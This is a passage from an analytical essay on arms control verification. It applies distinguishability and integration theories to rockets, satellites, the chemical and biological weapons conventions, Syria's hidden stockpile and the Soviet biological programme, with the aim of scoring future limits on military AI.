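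Their work also suggests ways to make inspection less damaging to the inspected state. Better sensors reduce the need for inspectors, and a state with a free press has fewer secrets to lose. A neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state is complying, though after the CIA's activities in Iraq a government might well doubt its neutrality. States could also ban everything that resembles the weapon. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, and spotted violations easily. No government would have accepted the economic loss. A scorer should therefore score the same version of a treaty on both axes, because a change that makes violations easier to detect may also require states to give up more.

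### Integration and the four zones

A scorer can estimate the disclosure cost before any negotiation by looking at a technology's integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Vaynman and Volpe judge integration by the range of uses and by the cost of each additional unit, since cheap technology spreads. They score the military and civilian sides separately. Armies use artillery widely, for example, but civilians use it for little beyond avalanche control.

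Integration raises the disclosure cost because inspectors also see whatever uses the same technology or is nearby. Suppose a treaty banned armed drones and let inspectors visit civilian drone factories. The inspectors could learn how fast the country might build military drones in a war, which factories to bomb, and how its best commercial power systems work. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments care most about protecting their armed forces, and second about economic power.

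Distinguishability and integration define four zones. In the permissive zone, a technology is easy to distinguish and has few uses, so neither detection nor disclosure should prevent a treaty. In the detection-constraint zone, military and civilian uses look alike but the technology is narrow, so states would need intrusive inspections and could tolerate them. In the disclosure-constraint zone, the weapon is easy to recognise but the technology is widespread, so states would avoid inspectors or restrict them tightly. In what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone, the technology is both hard to distinguish and widespread, so states would need inspections they could not tolerate. They expect military AI to fall in this zone.

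To test the theory, they compiled a list of 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as vehicles for weapons since the industrial revolution. They drew on existing lists of military technologies and checked the result against the full text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Five of the technologies changed so much over time that they divided each into two periods, which brought the total to 29 episodes.

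| Zone | Distinguishability | Integration | Episodes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | High | Low | 2 | Agreements in both |
| Disclosure constraint | High | High | 16 | Agreements in all, 3 of them imposed on defeated powers |
| Detection constraint | Low | Low | 6 | Agreements in 3, 2 of them with intrusive inspections |
| Dead | Low | High | 5 | Agreement in 1, with no means of verification |

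Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 episodes strongly support the theory, 1 supports it moderately and 5 are neutral. The neutral ones include the three in which the victors dictated terms, because the technology's effect is hard to isolate there.

The form of the agreements is the more persuasive evidence. In thirteen of the sixteen disclosure-zone episodes, no victor dictated the terms. In six of those thirteen, states relied entirely on national technical means, their own monitoring tools such as satellites and signals interception. In the other seven, states also used inspections in some agreements, but with restrictions. The Korean armistice let inspectors count weapons only at designated ports of entry. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited when and where inspectors could go. The INF Treaty ended its inspections after a set period.

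The four-zone scheme partly hides how strongly distinguishability seems to be linked to agreement. All 18 episodes with high distinguishability produced an agreement of some kind, compared with 4 of the 11 with low distinguishability. Among the distinguishable technologies, integration affected how states checked compliance but not whether they reached an agreement. A scorer therefore has reason to put distinguishability first when estimating whether a treaty is possible, and to use integration mainly to estimate what kind of checking the treaty could include. However, the counts treat narrow and sweeping limits alike, so they are weak evidence of how much states gave up.

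### How rockets and satellites changed zones

Rockets and satellites moved in opposite directions around 1970, though both belonged to the same space race.

| | Rockets to 1970 | Rockets after 1970 | Satellites to 1970 | Satellites after 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical characteristics | Same boosters for missiles and space launches | Space launchers larger and mostly liquid-fuelled | Similar hardware, telling orbits and signals | Often identical |
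| Development pathway | Closely shared | Largely parallel | Separate goals and designs | Converging, with commercial firms involved |
| Deployment pattern | Open launch pads for both | Missiles in silos or on mobile launchers | Spy satellites mostly in polar orbits | Many satellites do both jobs |
| Conversion speed | Worryingly fast | Considerable changes needed | Slow | Fast |
| Distinguishability | Low | High | High | Low |
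| Integration | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Zone | Detection constraint | Permissive | Permissive | Dead |

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers on each side. American satellites could already find the main Soviet space facilities, but according to a 1962 intelligence estimate, the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. The American plan would therefore have required both countries to declare their factories for space boosters, give notice of every launch and let observers examine the vehicle beforehand, according to the Vaynman and Volpe appendix. Moscow refused. American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections either, because observers might learn about US warheads.

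By the early 1970s, missiles and space launchers had become quite different. Missiles had to survive an attack and launch at short notice, so armies put them in hardened silos and later on trucks. Space launchers had to lift heavy loads, and their crews could spend days preparing them on an open pad. A 1971 American estimate easily distinguished the two. Washington dropped its demand for inspections, and the SALT I agreement of 1972 limited missile launchers, with each side using its own intelligence to monitor compliance.

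Two papers explain this success differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better reconnaissance satellites, which let each side count the other's silos. Vaynman and Volpe agree that satellites helped, but argue that missiles had also become easier to distinguish from space launchers, independently of the satellites. Both explanations can be true, since an agreement needs observers who can see a silo and know that it does not hold a space launcher. The choice of what to limit also mattered. SALT I limited launchers because satellites could detect them more easily than the missiles inside.

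Satellites had started in the easy zone. In 1969 an American analyst showed that anyone who knew the signs could often identify a Soviet satellite's purpose from published information. In 1967 the superpowers had signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit but has no inspections. American officials had considered inspecting launches but decided against it, partly to keep Soviet inspectors away from American spy satellites. They also saw little temptation to cheat, because ballistic missiles could deliver warheads better and more cheaply than bombs in orbit.

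Spacecraft then became able to manoeuvre and dock. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the superpowers negotiated over anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet side repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. Inspection might have settled the matter, but by then satellites guided weapons, carried military messages and served commercial customers. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the information inspectors would gain could "create an unacceptable risk". Talks failed again in 1981–82 and 1987–89, although the superpowers agreed on missile inspections in 1987.

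Military and civilian rockets may be becoming harder to tell apart again. The Vaynman and Volpe appendix notes that China and Iran have launched satellites from mobile launchers and that Iran has tested a solid-fuelled satellite launcher. Observers can still tell satellite launches from missile launches, but this may not last, so a scorer should date every placement and say which development would change it.

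### Weak points in the theory and its test

Vaynman and Volpe scored the technologies, placed them in zones and judged whether the outcomes fitted. They published their case studies and code book, so others can dispute any score, but a coder who knows that a treaty failed may be more likely to score the technology as hard to distinguish. Some categories also leave room for judgement. Modern biological and chemical weapons both have low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration, yet the study puts biological weapons in the dead zone and chemical weapons in the detection-constraint zone.

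The theory can also fit more than one outcome. It predicts that states in the detection-constraint zone face a "severe but surmountable" problem, so both a treaty with intrusive inspections and the failed missile freeze of 1964 count as strong support. The one agreement in the dead zone, on biological weapons, counts as moderate support because it lacks verification. These readings are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to refute. The permissive zone also has only two episodes and the dead zone five, so one changed grade would noticeably alter the results.

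For scoring AI, the most important gap in Vaynman and Volpe's data set is that it leaves out enabling technologies, meaning components, communications, production methods and anything else that cannot itself be a weapon or carry one. Their appendix grades twelve examples, and ten would fall in the dead zone, including semiconductors and high-performance computers. No international agreement limits any of the ten in the way an arms treaty would. Including them would have made the theory look stronger, but Vaynman and Volpe left them out because states had little reason to limit such things in the first place. The exclusion is fair to the theory, but it leaves the data set with no case in which states wanted to limit a general-purpose technology such as computing and tried to do so.

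The study also isolates technology by assuming "all else being equal", which can leave out other reasons for rejecting a limit. The 1964 freeze, for example, would have locked the Soviet Union into inferior numbers, so Moscow had a reason to refuse whether or not anyone could tell the rockets apart. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that policymakers have pursued disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time, citing the Nixon administration's negotiation of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A government seeking an advantage can reject an easily verified limit because that limit would help the other side.

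States can also negotiate for political reasons that have little to do with the weapon. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of the international system. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, puts the question of when adversaries negotiate at all before the question of how to enforce an agreement. Vaynman and Volpe accept that such factors matter, and mention that China seems unwilling to discuss limits until it catches up with the United States. A zone therefore describes the obstacles a technology poses to a treaty, and whether governments want a treaty is a separate judgement.

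### A score for treaties

Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, offer a more numerical approach. At a research sprint run by the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University, they scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. Four variables carry most of the weight:

| Variable | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism count | Number of ways to check compliance | 2.0 |
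| Access depth | How far inspectors may go | 2.0 |
| Trigger automaticity | Whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or refuse them | 1.5 |
| Phase coverage | How many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover | 1.5 |

Inspector independence and provisions on national technical means get less weight because the team considers them institutional arrangements that do not directly verify anything. The team chose the weights itself, and its online tool lets users adjust them and see how the ranking changes.

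The highest scores go to START I (58.69), New START (56.84), the INF Treaty (53.74) and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal (48.82). The Biological Weapons Convention scores 18.82 and the Seabed Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, 13.82. Treaties on high-risk weapons average about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones, with many exceptions. Wan and colleagues attribute the strongest regimes mainly to political symmetry, meaning that Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand checks from each other.

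The score rates treaties, so a scorer can't use it to tell how detectable a technology is. A system that rewards inspections would give few points to the 1922 naval treaty, which had none. The score is more useful as a record of how much inspection states have tolerated, which helps to estimate the upper limit in the Coe and Vaynman model. But it can miss important details even then. The Antarctic Treaty scores only 17.35, yet the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections under it decades before it accepted them at home, because they didn't threaten its other military secrets.

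### Combining several methods

Most monitoring uses several methods at once, and a scorer has to judge how well they work together. Suppose satellites have a 40 per cent chance of revealing a violation in time, intercepted communications 30 per cent and inspectors 20 per cent. These are invented figures. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three miss is

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336

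so at least one succeeds about 66 per cent of the time. That clears the 60 per cent that the earlier example needed to deter cheating. Satellites and interception alone would reach 58 per cent, so this treaty would need inspectors.

Methods often fail together, however, because a violator who takes care to hide from one tends to hide from the others. Suppose half of all violators are careless and half are careful:

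| Violator | Satellites | Interception | Inspectors | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 70% | 50% | 35% | 90% |
| Careful | 10% | 10% | 5% | 23% |
| Average | 40% | 30% | 20% | 57% |

Each method's average chance of detection is the same as before, but the combined chance falls to 57 per cent, below the level needed. The treaty also has to deter the careful violator, who faces only a 23 per cent chance of getting caught. In the extreme case, where the two weaker methods succeed only when the satellites do, they add nothing and the combined chance is 40 per cent.

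Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If three methods each wrongly report a violation 5 per cent of the time, independently of one another, at least one does so about 14 per cent of the time. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their main model but note that frequent ones make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that complies may be punished anyway.

The most useful method to add is one that a violator cannot defeat with the same precautions that would defeat the existing ones. For example, Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme from inspectors and foreign intelligence for years after the Gulf War. The programme came to light after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

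A scorer should record one detectability score for national technical means alone and another for the most intrusive inspection that the states concerned would plausibly accept. Beside the second score, the scorer should note how much harm the inspection's disclosures could do and whose secrets are at risk. If the first score is high enough for the capability's strategic value, that harm hardly matters. If only the second score is high enough, the treaty depends on whether the states will tolerate that harm.

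## The chemical and biological bans, one with inspectors and one without

A government can hide work on chemical or biological weapons inside an ordinary civilian industry, and nearly all states have signed treaties giving up both. Inspectors check that members comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, but the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Comparing the treaties gives only a rough test of the two scales, because they are twenty years apart and the Cold War ended in between.

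### The Geneva Protocol

Both treaties grew out of the 1925 Geneva Protocol. In 1915 Germany infected enemy horses with disease, the first modern use of biological weapons by a state, and released chlorine gas at Ypres. The other major armies soon had their own gas units. The protocol banned the use of both kinds of weapon in war, but only between parties, and many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind. States could keep making and storing the weapons, and nobody monitored them. Vaynman and Volpe describe the protocol as closer to a promise not to strike first than to a limit on weapons. They still count it as support for their theory, because states avoided the problem of detecting secret production by banning use, which is visible.

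The use of gas was visible, but that did not guarantee compliance with the protocol. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, although all four countries had joined the protocol. Germany and the Western Allies held large stocks in the Second World War but did not use them against each other on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation probably restrained them more than the protocol did, since both sides could answer with gas, while Ethiopia and Iran could not when the attacks on them began.

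A ban that relies on retaliation gives every state a reason to keep a stockpile. To give up their stockpiles, states needed some assurance that their rivals were destroying theirs too.

### What the chemical inspectors check

Talks on a complete chemical ban began in the United Nations' disarmament committee in 1980. Western states, led by the United States, refused to conclude a treaty without mandatory on-site inspections. The Soviet Union accepted inspections in 1987, and the convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It now has 193 members. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it.

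The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas, and in a quantity that fits that purpose. A waterworks can therefore legally hold chlorine, but filling a bomb with it is illegal. Because inspectors cannot observe a purpose, the convention also sorts chemicals into lists, called schedules, and sets stricter requirements for owners of the more dangerous ones.

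| Category | Examples | When a plant must declare | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: warfare agents and their closest precursors, with almost no peaceful use | Sarin, sulphur mustard, ricin | Practically any production; one tonne is the ceiling for a whole country | Regular, set by the risk at each site |
| Schedule 2: precursors with modest commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Above 1 tonne a year for most | 48 hours' notice, up to 96 hours on site |
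| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Above 30 tonnes a year | 120 hours' notice, up to 24 hours on site |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | Above 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours' notice, up to 24 hours on site |

Vaynman and Volpe give chlorine as an example for Schedule 3, but it is not on any of the schedules. Industry uses so much of it that inspectors would learn very little from declarations, and only the test of purpose covers it.

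Inspectors need to take samples because they cannot reliably identify a chemical by sight. Sarin and ethylene glycol, a common ingredient of antifreeze, are both clear, colourless, odourless liquids. Much of the equipment in a chemical plant can also make many different products, so inspectors can learn little from the outside of a building.

The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has about 500 staff and an annual budget of around 80 million euros. Before the pandemic they carried out about 240 industry inspections a year among some 5,000 plants. If they chose plants at random, each would have about a 5 per cent chance of a visit in a given year and about a 39 per cent chance over ten years. Riskier plants have a higher chance because the OPCW inspects them more often. Even at these odds, a government that wants nerve gas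 has little reason to make it at a plant on the list. Routine inspection rules out the easiest disguise, production inside a declared commercial factory, so a violator has to build and hide a separate site.

The OPCW has had its clearest success with weapons that states admitted to owning. A new member must declare its stockpile and production facilities, and inspectors then check the inventory and watch its destruction. Eight countries had destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent under this system by July 2023, when the United States destroyed its last declared munition. Russia had held about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000, amounts that are easy to count once a state discloses them.

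### How industry limited the inspectors' access

The inspections nearly became too intrusive for states to accept. Once Moscow had agreed to them in principle, negotiators had to decide how to verify compliance at thousands of civilian facilities worldwide. Governments feared that inspections would expose military sites unrelated to chemical weapons, and companies feared losing trade secrets.

Negotiators eased both fears with a procedure called managed access. Inspectors may visit the site, but the host may lock away documents or equipment and cover sensitive machinery. The chemical companies helped write the rules that protect commercial information. They were already used to government inspectors, because chemical plants can poison their neighbours, and many countries required detailed reports on how each plant operated. Vaynman and Volpe add that the industry's technology was mature by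 the 1990s, so a competitor could learn little of value from seeing it.

Industry's cooperation thus reduced the harm from disclosure without making inspections useless, but it also let hosts hide some things. How much a violator could exploit this depends on what an inspector needs to see, and a sample from a pipe often reveals more than the company's files.

The convention also has a stronger tool, the challenge inspection, for sites that nobody has declared. Any member may demand one anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31, vote against it within 12 hours. The team gives at least 12 hours' notice before it lands, and the host may then take up to 108 hours to let it into the site. Those five days are enough time to clean a laboratory,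 though probably not to move a large arsenal unnoticed, since inspectors can watch the exits while they wait. Once inside the site, the team has up to 84 hours to inspect it.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Britain blamed Russia for the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, but it asked the OPCW to test samples collected in England instead of requesting an inspection in Russia. A government has several reasons to hold back. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to have been cleared. The choice of site can reveal where the accuser's intelligence came from, and the accused can demand an inspection in return. The right to request an inspection may still deter some violations, but nobody can measure that effect. Anyone who scores the convention's detectability by the strength of its challenge-inspection rules is relying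 on a procedure that has never been used.

### Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after rockets filled with sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people that August in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. It agreed to disclose and hand over its stockpile under Russian and American pressure and to avert air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Openly keeping the weapons had become riskier for Bashar al-Assad's government, though they were no less valuable to it.

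Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which ships carried out of the country in 2014, during its civil war. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors have verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, and other countries have destroyed all the declared chemicals that left Syria that year.

The declaration was false, and inspectors said so early. From 2014 an OPCW team checked it against the available evidence and listed 26 problems. By May 2026 Syria had resolved seven, and the other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions. Assad's forces went on using chemical weapons, including sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018, and the United States answered both attacks with air strikes. In 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to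 declare what it still had. Syria did none of what the council asked, and in 2021 the member states suspended several of its rights, including its vote.

Inspectors had better access rights in Syria than the convention normally gives them. A 2013 decision let them visit any site that another member identified as part of the programme, without that member having to use the challenge procedure. The bombs stayed hidden anyway. Inspectors could tell from samples and from contradictions in the paperwork that the government was lying, but they did not know where to search. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now has information suggesting that more than 100 others may have been involved.

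After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government invited the inspectors in. They visited more than 20 sites, interviewed former weapons experts and took samples from buried barrels that contained warfare agents. At one location near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared before anyone could account for them. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 forced the team to leave in March. It returned, and in May it found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, along with thousands of pages of documents. The United Nations' disarmament chief called this a "momentous discovery" (UN Geneva, 2026). According to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, the head of the OPCW said the find confirmed that the former regime had withheld information and had tried and failed to mislead inspectors.

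Hammoud (2026), writing for the new government's news agency in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, reported that some of the bombs matched the type used at Khan Shaykhun and some of the rockets matched the type used at Ghouta. Syria has since amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites and a chemical used in making nerve agents. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that inspectors then confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014. Shatta (2026) reported in *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* that a first missile was destroyed in November.

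The new government has an interest in showing how much its predecessor hid, but the OPCW's reports confirm the main facts. Even with a cooperative government, the record may never be complete. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts that a fully accurate declaration is possible, partly because Israeli air strikes have complicated the search for remnants.

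Syria is the hardest case the inspectors have faced, so it is better evidence of the system's limits than of its usual performance. The OPCW detected the violation in time for others to respond, but suspension and two rounds of air strikes did not end the programme. Part of the failure was therefore in enforcement, which a better detectability score would not have fixed.

### Why the biological ban has no inspectors

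In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. American officers had trouble saying when they would use them. The agents take days to work, weather can scatter or kill them, and the infection can spread back to the army that released them. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

The administration had other reasons too. American trials at sea in the 1960s had suggested that the weapons could work, with aircraft spreading an agent over very large areas. Scientists who advised the government, among them the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, argued that this was a reason to stop, because a rich nuclear power had nothing to gain by perfecting a cheap means of mass killing that poorer countries could then copy. The administration also wanted to answer critics of its use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

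The questions used to score strategic value distinguish these arguments well. American officials doubted the weapon's reliability and the user's control over it. They had a substitute they could rely on and did not expect to keep the weapon to themselves. A scorer who asked only how much damage it could do would have rated it much higher than the officials did.

The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans the development and possession of agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes but, unlike the chemical convention, sets no numerical limits. It has no inspectorate, only a support unit of about four people who help with meetings and paperwork. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members hold vetoes.

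The drafters of the Biological Weapons Convention left out verification on purpose. Vaynman and Volpe quote the judgement that on-site inspection would have been "unacceptably intrusive to the Soviet Union". The drafters also recognised how widely biological research was spreading through science and commerce. American officials accepted the omission partly because they thought nobody had much reason to cheat. They had reviewed biological weapons, found little military benefit and given them up.

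### The Soviet programme

The Soviet government enlarged its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. From the early 1970s, Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made real medicines and vaccines, did much of the work. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

Soviet officials seem to have suspected that the American programme had continued in secret. If so, the lack of inspections did harm in two ways. It allowed the Soviet Union to cheat, and it left the United States with no good way to prove its own compliance.

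In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Washington raised its suspicions in 1980, but no one had the right to inspect the plant. The meat story was plausible because anthrax occurs in livestock, and in 1988 Soviet doctors visiting the United States persuaded a number of American scientists that it was true.

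Insiders settled the matter. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme far larger than Western intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, moved to the United States in 1992, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme that year. A team led by Meselson, who had earlier thought the meat story plausible, then visited the city, mapped where the victims had been, and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the military plant on a single day.

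Seventeen years passed between the convention's entry into force in 1975 and Yeltsin's admission. As Wasil and colleagues point out, the convention relied on states to report on themselves, and defectors supplied the information that self-reporting could not. The outbreak was an accident that happened near a city, and a better-run programme might have produced no such clue.

### The failed protocol and the current talks

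After these revelations the members tried to add the missing checks. They began negotiating a protocol in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required certain laboratories and plants to make declarations, and a new organisation would have visited them and investigated suspected violations.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials said it would not catch a determined cheat and would put trade secrets and biodefence work at risk. More intrusive visits would catch more cheats but also expose more secrets. A government can consistently make both objections if it thinks no level of inspection is both useful and tolerable, and in that situation Coe and Vaynman's model allows no deal. A review conference that December broke up over the issue. When it resumed in 2002, members settled for yearly meetings, which may be why Vaynman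 and Volpe date the protocol's failure to 2002.

Since 1985 the countries in the Australia Group have coordinated export controls on materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. They share information with each other but have no formal way to verify anything.

The members began a new attempt in 2022. A working group on strengthening the convention held its ninth session in August 2026 and had five days of negotiation left, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit. The group must send recommendations on seven subjects, including compliance and verification, to a review conference in 2027. In August delegates made progress on a body to follow scientific developments. They remained divided over transfer controls, because some states want easier access to biological materials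 and equipment while others insist on their right to refuse transfers. On 7 December the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the group that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

### Why similar technologies produced different treaties

Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and post-1953 biotechnology the same ratings but put only the biological case in the dead zone. Their appendix explains that when a technology's military and civilian integration differ, the outcome depends on which of the two worries governments more. Governments overcame the chemical industry's objections, but in the biological case companies were guarding new discoveries and resisted strongly.

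The explanation fits 2001 much better than 1972, because biotechnology companies had a great deal to protect by 2001, while in 1972 there was hardly an industry to object. Vaynman and Volpe themselves report that civilian uses grew rapidly after 1973, when scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and that American regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug in 1982. They begin the period of high integration in 1953 because scientists discovered the structure of DNA that year.

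If a coder began that period in 1973 instead, the 1972 convention would fall in the earlier period, when both kinds of integration were low. The theory would then predict that states need intrusive inspections and accept them, but the convention has none. Changing the date does not help the theory explain the case, so something besides technology affected the outcome.

Soviet politics is the best candidate to explain why the 1972 biological ban had no inspectors. At the time, Moscow rejected on-site inspection for all kinds of weapon. The chemical talks support this explanation, because they ran for seven years without inspections as an option and moved quickly once Moscow accepted them in 1987. Chemical plants had not become any easier to monitor by then. Moscow also accepted inspectors at missile factories that year, under the INF Treaty.

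Politics alone cannot explain why the inspection talks failed in 2001, when the Soviet Union had been gone for a decade and the main objection came from the United States. Vaynman and Volpe's argument about commercial secrecy and the secrecy of biodefence explain it better. Biodefence laboratories grow dangerous agents to test vaccines and detectors, so an inspector would learn which threats a country could not yet defend against.

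Vaynman and Volpe's comparison leaves out physical quantity, though it is an obvious difference between the weapons. To affect a battle, an army needs tonnes of nerve gas, as well as precursors, corrosion-resistant equipment and filled shells, all of which inspectors can count. A biological programme can keep a few vials and grow more when needed. Destroying a biological stockpile therefore removes much less of the capability, and the breakout time from a vaccine plant may be weeks.

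Quantity is only a partial explanation. Germs are hard to track because the amounts are small, but UN inspectors still found traces of a biological arsenal in Iraq. They discovered that the country had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in July 1995 to having made biological agents, a month before the defection of Saddam's son-in-law exposed the rest of the programme. A programme large enough to produce an arsenal leaves quantities to account for, whereas a small research programme may not. Chemical weapons can also be hard to track, as Syria shows, because a few dozen bombs are enough for a massacre and easy to hide, whatever the total tonnage.

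| Explanation | No checks in 1972 | Inspectors in 1993 | Failure in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet politics | Strong | Strong: Moscow changed its position in 1987 | Weak |
| Commercial secrecy | Weak: the industry barely existed | Strong: a mature, regulated industry had less to hide | Strong |
| Physical quantity | Moderate: inspection promised less | Moderate: large stocks to count and destroy | Moderate |

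Physical quantity is the only explanation that at least partly applies in every column, but it isn't decisive in any. The other two depend heavily on the date. A scorer who uses integration alone to estimate the harm from disclosure will miss this, because the chemical industry is among the most widespread in the world and still let inspectors in. It helps to ask how quickly the field is changing and whether government inspectors already visit its plants.

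### Scores for the two weapons

The scores below use evidence from about the time of each treaty.

| | Chemical weapons, late 1980s | Biological weapons, about 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to a nuclear power | Low to medium | Low in American eyes, high in Soviet eyes |
| Value to a weaker state | Medium to high | Uncertain: cheap, but hard to use |
| Detectability by national technical means alone | Low for production, medium for large stocks | Low |
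| Detectability with the most intrusive inspections states would accept | High for declared stocks, low to medium for hidden ones | Low: Moscow would accept no inspections |

The strategic value of chemical weapons to a nuclear power can't be scored simply as "low", because both superpowers kept tens of thousands of tonnes and the United States resumed production in 1987 after an 18-year pause. But masks and protective suits reduced the weapons' effect on a prepared army, and both countries had better ways to destroy targets. Weaker states had fewer alternatives. Egypt has long linked its refusal to join the convention to Israel's nuclear weapons, and Syria built its arsenal largely as a counterweight to Israel. States also used chemical weapons against rebels and civilians who had no protection. These differences support scoring each type of actor separately, because states with little to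 lose signed early, while those with the most to lose stayed out or cheated.

The biological ban is the more serious warning, because Washington and Moscow disagreed in the same years about what biological weapons were worth. The map predicts that states will accept a ban on good faith when a weapon has low value and its development is hard to detect, and they did. But the prediction requires the value to be low for every important party, and American officials had good evidence only about the weapons' value to the United States. The Soviet budgets and laboratories that would have revealed their mistake were as well hidden as the weapons. When development is hard to detect, it is also hard to estimate how much a rival values a capability, so a scorer should give that estimate as a wide range.

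The two histories support replacing a single detectability grade with separate scores for whether outsiders can confirm what a state declares, whether they can tell that it is hiding something, and whether they can find what it hides. The chemical inspectors have done very well at confirming declarations. They were right about Syria's deception for a decade but could not locate the bombs. In the biological case, outsiders had only suspicion. The Sverdlovsk outbreak gave grounds for it, but a plausible story could then weaken it.

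Most members of the biological ban have probably never wanted the weapons, but the ban may have kept others from starting programs. Guterres credits the convention with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years. Both effects are hard to separate from the weapons' low value to most armies, since states that have no use for a weapon would forgo it with or without a treaty.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that no treaty at all might have been better than one with such serious violations. Their argument is weaker because the United States had decided to disarm three years before the treaty, so the treaty did not cause it to give up weapons it would otherwise have kept. The treaty may have made Western governments less watchful, though American suspicions in 1980 suggest that some officials kept watching. The treaty also gave Britain and the United States a legal commitment to cite when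 they pressed Moscow about Pasechnik's account.

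## Nuclear weapons, where high value met inspection

Nuclear weapons are the strongest evidence that states can control a valuable weapon. No other weapon has as much strategic value, yet for half a century most governments have let foreign inspectors weigh, sample and seal their nuclear material.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to make nuclear weapons. In return, members may have civilian nuclear energy, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea left, and all four built weapons. In separate agreements, Washington and Moscow capped their long-range missiles and bombers. A 2017 treaty bans nuclear weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed country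 has joined it.

A single entry for "nuclear weapons" on the map would hide the reason for this pattern, which is that each limit takes something different from the states that accept it. West Germany and Japan gave up the bomb but kept American protection, which was a fairly good substitute. The superpowers' caps took away only the last part of very large arsenals. Abolition would take away the deterrent itself. It would also need much better detection, because ten hidden warheads would add less than 1 per cent to a Russian force capped at 1,550 deployed warheads, but would make their owner the world's only nuclear power if nobody were allowed any.

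### Uranium and plutonium as the bottleneck

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction and in practice is either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the fissile isotope, and centrifuges raise that share by spinning the uranium as a gas. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb usually needs about 90. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a chemical process called reprocessing separates it from the spent fuel.

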